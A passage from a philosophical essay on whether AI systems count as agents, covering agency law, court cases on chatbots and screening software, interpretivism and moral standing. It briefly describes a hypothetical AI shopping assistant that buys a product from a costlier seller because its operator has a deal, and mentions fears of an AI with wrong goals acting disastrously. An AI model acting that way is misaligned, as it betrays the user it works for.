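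Experience made a much bigger difference than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34. The experiment gives some support to the idea that inexperienced people are easier to influence, but little to the fear that changing a verb will lead people to hold a company less responsible.

It also bears on three questions that Timaite and Castelle put to people who use AI agents: whether they would praise or blame the agent, whether they consider it answerable for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. They suggest that if any of these sounds absurd, AI agents do not yet have agency in the social sense. The question about presents does sound absurd, but the one about blame doesn't seem to have puzzled the students, who gave the AI about 50 out of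 100. By Timaite and Castelle's standard, Dr. A.I. met only some of the conditions for social agency.

They want regulators to make such licences explicit, and they point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. However, the permits belonged to Cruise, which had to answer to the regulator. Licensing a company to run cars is different from accepting that what a car does is the car's own action.

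### Agents in law

The legal concept of an agent is relational by definition. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, describes a relationship in which two people, the *principal* and the *agent*, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) both start from this definition. A person's own traits are not enough to make her an agent in this sense. A woman who sells a house for her brother is his agent while she negotiates the price, but not when she buys something for herself.

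The legal concept also reverses the usual link between agency and self-governance. A philosopher may count someone as more fully an agent because she sets her own aims, but a legal agent must pursue someone else's. Riedl and Desai give the example of a person who sends a document by overnight mail for a principal. If the principal doesn't specify a courier, the agent has *implied authority* to make any choice she can reasonably understand the task to require. If the principal set a limit of $100 and she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. She also has a duty of loyalty, so if she is given $10,000 to buy goods and finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the difference.

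AI shopping assistants raise the same problems. Riedl and Desai mention one that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They also imagine an assistant that finds a product for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break her duty of loyalty.

Even so, software does not fit the legal definition. A program cannot consent to act for someone in the way the law requires, and a court cannot fine it or send it to prison. Under the Restatement's comments, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is treated as an instrument of the people who use it. Performance does not change this status, so a program that booked flights perfectly for years without supervision could still be an instrument.

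The law requires an agent to be a person, so AI systems that don't qualify may still be agents in the broader sense of things that act, as dogs are. Legal agency is relational, but other kinds of agency may not be. For example, someone can be able to do a job without having the contract that would make them an employee.

### Apparent authority

One part of agency law, the doctrine of *apparent authority*, does give an observer a central role. Suppose a shopkeeper tells her assistant never to offer discounts, then leaves him in charge of the till, and he offers a customer ten per cent off. The assistant had no actual authority to do so, but the customer had no way of knowing that. The shopkeeper may have to honour the price because her own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the assistant could speak for the shop.

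Both conditions limit what an observer's belief can do. If the assistant offered to sell the whole building for a pound, a customer could not reasonably believe him. If a stranger slipped behind the counter while the shopkeeper was out, the customer's belief might be reasonable, but the shopkeeper would normally have done nothing to cause it. Someone can also have apparent authority without being an agent. For example, if the shopkeeper never told a regular supplier that an employee had left, the supplier's belief that he still worked for her could bind her to a deal he made.

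Apparent authority is therefore a good model for relational claims that a reasonable interpretation can affect who owes what to whom, but a poor model for claims that the interpretation is true.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, according to another page on the site. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia.

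Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could reasonably rely on it. In February 2024 it awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

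In this case, a company did what Timaite and Castelle warn about and tried to avoid blame by treating its software as separate from itself. The attempt failed, and calling the chatbot its legal agent would not have helped. A principal is generally bound by what an agent says with actual or apparent authority, so an airline with a human agent at the desk would have faced much the same claim. Companies gain more from presenting software as independent than from presenting it as their agent.

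The tribunal decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, so it did not need the doctrine of apparent authority. It handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But an American judge took a similar approach to a larger dispute later that year. Derek Mobley, who said he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed his discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since he alleged that they had handed it the job of rejecting candidates. In her reasoning the agent was the company, even though software did the rejecting. She did not rule on whether there had been any discrimination.

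Courts may also have to decide what somebody believed. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The other side wanted to cancel the trades as an obvious mistake, so the court had to decide whether the seller had known of the mistake. It looked at what the programmer had known and believed, reasoning that the program could only do what he had written. This is easy to accept for a program with fixed rules, but the programmer of a system that learns from experience, as AlphaZero does, may never have had any belief about the particular offer it would make.

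Some writers would deal with such cases by giving AI systems their own legal standing. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency, so one can ask whether an AI system should be a legal agent without first deciding whether it is a moral one. The law already treats companies as persons without settling whether they have minds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that societies assign AI systems whatever bundle of obligations best solves a practical problem. For instance, if an AI system has no owner, making the system itself subject to sanctions would at least give its victims something to claim against.

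Holding an AI system liable helps only if the system has assets. Timaite and Castelle cite the legal scholar Anat Lior, who calls AI agents "inherently insolvent" and thinks the people behind them should remain liable, as employers are for their staff. If a court had accepted Air Canada's chatbot as a separate person with no money, Moffatt would have won his case against the chatbot but received no compensation.

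## Whether being treated as an agent makes something an agent

A court could make a chatbot a legal person by deciding to treat it as one. Whether people can make something an agent in the same way is harder to say, and the strongest version of the relational view depends on it. Its argument about autonomy runs as follows:

1. People treat some systems that lack autonomy as agents, and they do not treat some autonomous systems as agents.
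2. Being an agent consists in being treated as one.
3. Therefore some systems that lack autonomy are agents and some autonomous systems are not, so autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is fairly safe, even if soldiers who coax a robot are partly joking. Most people who reject the argument will reject premise 2.

"Treat" in premise 2 could refer to how people actually treat a system, to treatment that predicts the system well, or to how a well-informed observer would treat it. It must mean the same thing in premise 1, or the conclusion doesn't follow. Each version of the argument therefore needs its own examples. A soldier who coaxes his robot actually treats it as an agent, but this doesn't show that treating it that way helps him predict the robot, or that a well-informed observer would do the same.

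| What makes something an agent | An agent with little autonomy | Autonomous but not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| People treat it as one | A robot that a soldier coaxes | A lift |
| Treating it as one predicts it well | A chess computer | A pacemaker |
| A well-informed observer would treat it as one | A chess computer, if she can't follow its program | A pacemaker |

All three versions lead to the same conclusion about autonomy, but only the first version's examples depend on how people happen to behave towards machines.

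### Mistakes in both directions

If whether something is an agent depends only on how people actually treat it, a whole community can't be wrong about what is an agent. Yet people seem to treat some things as agents that aren't, and fail to recognize some that are. *Rethinking personhood and agency* gives the example of a kitchen chair that collapses under someone. If she accuses the chair of wanting to hurt her, she is wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone agreed with her.

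People also overlook agents, as they may have done with recommender systems. A clearer case is a patient with locked-in syndrome who blinks to get his doctors' attention, but they mistake the blinks for a reflex.

The best reply is an analogy with money. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, and it is still money when one shopkeeper refuses it. Similarly, one person could be wrong about whether something is an agent, even if the community as a whole could not be.

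But people can discover that something was already an agent, whereas shells become money only when a community starts accepting them as payment. When a doctor realises that her patient has been blinking on purpose, she learns that he was already acting while everyone thought otherwise. If being an agent depended on actually being treated as one, he would have become an agent only when she noticed.

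People may also disagree about whether a system is an agent, as users of ChatGPT did. If we say that ChatGPT is an agent *for* one user and not for another, then the argument shows only that autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent for someone, which adds little to premise 1.

*Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry, 2021) allows for mistakes in a better way. Curry defends *interpretivism* about belief, the view that to have a belief is to be aptly interpretable as having it. In his example, George pretends to be a vegetarian on ethical grounds to impress his new boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. In Nadia's conception, someone with that belief refuses burgers even when alone. George does not refuse them when alone, so he does not fit her conception and does not have the belief, even though she thinks he does. On this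 account, beliefs depend on the conceptions that interpreters actually have, but not on their judgements about particular people.

One could extend this to agency by saying that something is an agent if it fits people's conception of one, whether or not they have noticed that it does. That would explain how doctors can overlook a patient. It would also weaken the example of the bomb-disposal robot, because the interviewee who called a destroyed robot "just a machine, a tool" apparently didn't think it fitted his own conception of an agent.

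However, this account probably does not make belief or agency depend on interpretation. Whether George fits Nadia's conception of an ethical vegetarian depends on how he tends to behave, and he would behave the same way if nobody had any such conception. The philosopher Krzysztof Poslajko pointed out that Curry's account of how people attribute beliefs is compatible with theories on which beliefs do not depend on interpreters. Curry accepts this but still holds that a pattern of dispositions is a belief only in relation to someone's conception of that belief.

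People's conceptions also determine what many other words apply to. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, which changed what people call Pluto but not Pluto itself.

### Predicting what a system will do next

If premise 2 refers to treatment that predicts well, people can easily be wrong about what is an agent, because their predictions can fail. But this version would wrongly count a machine with a giant lookup table as an agent, and also any deterministic system if observers could attribute whatever goal they liked.

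The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises a different objection. Many people fear that a powerful AI system will one day do something disastrous that it has never done before, often because they think it will be an agent with the wrong goal. Shah asks why, if being an agent only means being predictable in terms of goals, the system should remain predictable in those terms in a situation nobody has observed, such as one involving human extinction.

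Suppose a delivery robot has always carried its parcels to a red door at the end of a corridor. Its goal may be to reach the red door or the end of the corridor, or it may just be repeating a fixed series of movements. All three descriptions fit every delivery so far, so we can't tell from past deliveries which is right, though we might be able to tell from the robot's program. If someone repaints the doors so that a different one is red, a robot that seeks the red door will stop there instead. If someone blocks the corridor, a robot with either goal may look for another route, while one that repeats its movements will run into the barrier.

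A defender of a relational definition can reply that something is an agent only if treating it as one would continue to predict its behavior well in new situations. This is a good reply, but it means people may have to examine how a system works to find out whether it is an agent.

Defining agency this way also leaves the behaviour unexplained. A fragile glass is one that breaks easily, so its fragility does little to explain why it breaks easily. The explanation lies in the structure of the glass. Similarly, if being an agent just means being predictable in terms of goals, calling the robot an agent can't explain why it is predictable in those terms.

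Shah thinks the intentional stance is a good account of the ordinary human concept of agency. His objection does not refute the definition, and he doesn't claim that it does. But he argues that predictions about dangerous AI need other support, such as facts about how a system works or what kinds of behaviour its training tends to produce.

### What a well-informed observer would have to know

Premise 2 might instead refer to an observer who knows enough to avoid ordinary mistakes. Byrne examines a similar claim about belief, which he finds in the work of Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this view, someone has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute it to her. The interpreter is an idealised human being who, in Dennett's version, watches closely and never makes a mistake.

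Defining the interpreter as someone who already knows what everyone believes would make the claim empty, like saying that a rock is granite if and only if someone who knew what every rock was would call it granite.

Without that stipulation, Byrne argues, the interpreter will miss some beliefs. He imagines a person who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. She believed a rabbit was there, because she would have mentioned it if she had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. But an interpreter who watched her every movement couldn't have known that she believed this.

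A defender could give the interpreter knowledge of what the walker would have done in situations that never arose. Byrne replies that people who interpret others in real life don't have vast amounts of such knowledge, so the interpreter would no longer be an idealised version of them.

In another example, an extremely perceptive person believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is interpreting her. If someone started to interpret her, she would notice and change her mind, so no interpreter could ever correctly attribute that belief to her.

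These examples are less of a problem for a claim about agency, because an observer who misses the belief about the rabbit can still see that the walker is an agent. In a footnote, Byrne considers a weaker claim of this kind, that if an ideal interpreter would judge that something has any beliefs and desires at all, it does. He thinks this claim can be made very hard to refute, though he suspects its appeal rests on a bad argument.

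The weaker claim could support only half of the conclusion about autonomy. If an ideal interpreter would attribute beliefs and desires to a system with little autonomy, that would be a reason to think autonomy isn't necessary for agency. But the claim doesn't imply that a system lacks beliefs and desires when the interpreter wouldn't attribute them, so it can't show that autonomy isn't sufficient for agency.

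Even if the observer's judgements matched the facts perfectly, premise 2 would not follow. An accurate thermometer shows 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees, but its reading doesn't make the room that temperature. Byrne similarly sees no obvious reason to treat either side of such an "if and only if" statement as more basic. A defender of premise 2 has to show that a system is an agent *because* a well-informed observer would treat it as one, although the more natural view is that she would treat it as an agent because it is one.

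### Who interprets the interpreter?

Interpreting is something that agents do. If Anna is an agent only because Ben interprets her as one, then Ben must be an agent too, so someone must interpret Ben. Either this chain never ends, or it leads back to Anna, or it stops with an agent whom nobody interprets. If it stops, then something can be an agent without being interpreted as one.

A defender of the relational definition might accept that Anna and Ben are each agents because the other interprets them as one, since people do interpret one another. Two people can be friends partly because each regards the other as a friend, and that circularity is harmless. But they can form opinions of each other before they become friends, whereas Anna can't start interpreting Ben without already having some beliefs about him.

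Curry discusses a historical version of this objection, that our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could evolve the ability to interpret anyone. He replies that they did have beliefs relative to the conceptions we use when we imagine these ancestors. If we set our conceptions aside, he finds it perfectly imaginable that our ancestors had only dispositions, which amounted to beliefs only once people began interpreting one another.

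This reply is coherent, because later ideas can make new descriptions of the past true. English soldiers in 1340 were fighting in the Hundred Years' War, although nobody could have called it that at the time. But they didn't need later historians in order to fight, and it is hard to believe that an early hunter needed later interpreters in order to chase a deer.

Dennett can avoid the regress by requiring only that someone *could* successfully interpret a thing, so nobody has to interpret it. His account still seems circular, because it explains having beliefs as being predictable by someone who ascribes beliefs, and ascribing a belief seems to involve having one. For this reason, Byrne denies that such an account tells us what it is to have a belief.

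Some philosophers start from a kind of aim that is simpler than belief. A frog snaps at flies because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so, and its snapping is aimed at flies whether or not anyone describes it that way. Humans may have built on this by training each other to respond in more complicated ways, until they could describe one another as believing and wanting things. This is a plausible way to stop the regress, but if a frog that snaps at a fly is already acting, then some agents do not depend on interpreters.

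### Agency as the best explanation

The success of treating a system as an agent could be evidence that it is one without being what makes it one. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes this for people who find Dennett's account too dependent on interpretation. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. If the best way to explain a system is to treat it as having beliefs and goals, that is evidence that it is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

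In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives a fuller argument with two premises. The first is that our best explanations of human behaviour have to depict people as agents who make choices, and that this is compatible with the rest of science. The second is that we may provisionally take something to be real if our best explanations can't do without it and it is compatible with the rest of science.

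List gives the example of two taxi drivers, one of whom takes him to Victoria Station and the other, a day later, to King's Cross. What the two journeys have in common would be extremely hard to describe in purely physical terms, but easy to describe in terms of intentions, since each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there. The absence of these intentions from physics doesn't show that they are unreal, just as the absence of unemployment from quantum mechanics doesn't show that unemployment is unreal.

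Requiring an assumption to be compatible with the rest of science addresses the worry that it may be useful but false. Builders can successfully treat the ground as flat, but this doesn't show that the Earth is flat, because the rest of science contradicts that claim. Describing a person as having goals doesn't contradict a description of her neurons, so both can be true.

On List's view, people could be agents before anyone interpreted them, and a whole community could fail to recognize an agent. His view also supports the conclusion about autonomy without premise 2. List argues that AI systems that do nothing until prompted can still be agents while they carry out a task. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended. Autonomy isn't sufficient for agency either, since we can explain a pacemaker's pulses with a simple timing rule, without attributing beliefs or goals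 to it.

List's account of free will also explains why the soldier is a better candidate for the agent than the robot he steers. It requires that an agent's own mental states make the difference to what the agent does, and whether the robot turns left depends on the soldier's intention.

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to AI agents that combine a language model with memory and the ability to plan and act. One example is Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*. He argues that the only workable explanation of Voyager's behaviour is that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

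Deciding when an explanation requires an agent is difficult. In an early version of his paper, List attributed free will to a system only if it was *indispensable* to view it as an agent that makes choices. He excluded the chess computer because one can describe it as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. But he acknowledged in a footnote that this description may not leave out the computer's choices if one can only state the rule by mentioning the goal it serves. In a later version, List asks only for "good explanatory reasons" to view the system as an agent, a lower standard that a chess computer might meet even if it fails the earlier one.

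The observer may also matter more than List intends. He writes that a purely physical explanation of the taxi journeys is "perhaps impossible, in practice", and what is possible in practice depends on who is explaining. His best answer is Dennett's argument about real patterns, that even someone who could do all the physics would miss what the journeys have in common.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List's standard inflates the concept of free will and invites people to evade responsibility. List can answer the second objection, because he thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought, which he says animals arguably lack. A machine's agency also doesn't excuse the people behind it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay if the dog bites a visitor.

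### Agency, experience and moral standing

Even if a machine really is an agent, it may not be possible to wrong it. Something has *moral standing* if people should take account of it for its own sake, and many philosophers think this requires experiences, such as pain. But a system is interpretable as an agent if beliefs and goals explain what it does, whether or not it has experiences. A company can have goals without feeling anything, and the people surveyed about minds also distinguished the capacity to plan from the capacity to feel.

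In animals, agency and experience seem to go together. A dog looking for food has a nervous system much like ours and shares much of our evolutionary history, so it is reasonable to infer that it feels hunger. A language model may behave like a person, but its behaviour has very different causes, so the behaviour is weaker evidence of experience. Some philosophers think experience depends on how a system processes information, not on its physical makeup. They could accept that a machine has experiences, but would need evidence about its processing as well as successful predictions of its behaviour. Martela attributes agency to the AI systems he discusses, but does not take this to imply that they are conscious.

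The philosophers Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) reject the idea that moral standing comes from a thing's properties. In the reasoning they oppose, as Coeckelbergh (2015) describes it, a thing has moral standing because it has some property, such as the ability to suffer, and anything with that property has moral standing. He points out that utilitarians and their deontological opponents both assume that moral standing comes from properties.

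Coeckelbergh and Gunkel focus instead on interactions, relationships and context. A family may name its dog, nurse it when it is ill and bury it in the garden, but eat pigs that can suffer just as much. Someone who asks only what each animal can feel will miss how people come to treat them so differently. *Towards a social-relational approach* applies the same idea to robots. It describes humans and robots as "relational entities", whose identity depends on their relations with others, so living with robots would change people too.

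The relational approach has some appeal because nobody can directly observe another being's experiences. Parents, for example, comfort a baby without first requiring proof that it is conscious.

Critics object that relational accounts make moral standing depend on who happens to care. A stray dog would matter less than a pet, and slaves would have only as much standing as their society gave them. *How We Respond to Robots and Whether It Matters Morally* argues that Coeckelbergh, John Danaher and Robert Sparrow all make moral status depend on human responses, and concludes that such accounts cannot explain moral status.

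*Dangerous liaisons* raises a related problem about human moral status. Some philosophers hold that this status comes from the practices through which people learn to respect and value each other. Social AI can now take part in those practices, so if a man values his chatbot more than his neighbour, this view makes it hard to say why the neighbour should matter more.

"Towards a social-relational approach" replies that people can and must critically evaluate differences between societies. A relational thinker can therefore condemn a society that keeps slaves. But she needs grounds for doing so, and the most obvious grounds are facts about the slaves, namely that they suffer and have aims of their own.

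Byrne points out that moral facts could depend on judgement without varying between societies, if the relevant judge is an ideal impartial observer. A relational account could also reply, then, that something has moral standing if such an observer would care about it. Slaves would have full standing even if nobody in their society cared about them. But the observer needs a reason to care about slaves and not about stones. If her reason is that slaves can suffer, moral standing still depends on their properties.

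Uncertainty about AI systems supports the same conclusion. If moral standing consisted simply in how people treat a thing, a company unsure whether its AI system had moral standing could settle the question by treating the system well. But the company still wouldn't know whether the system could suffer.
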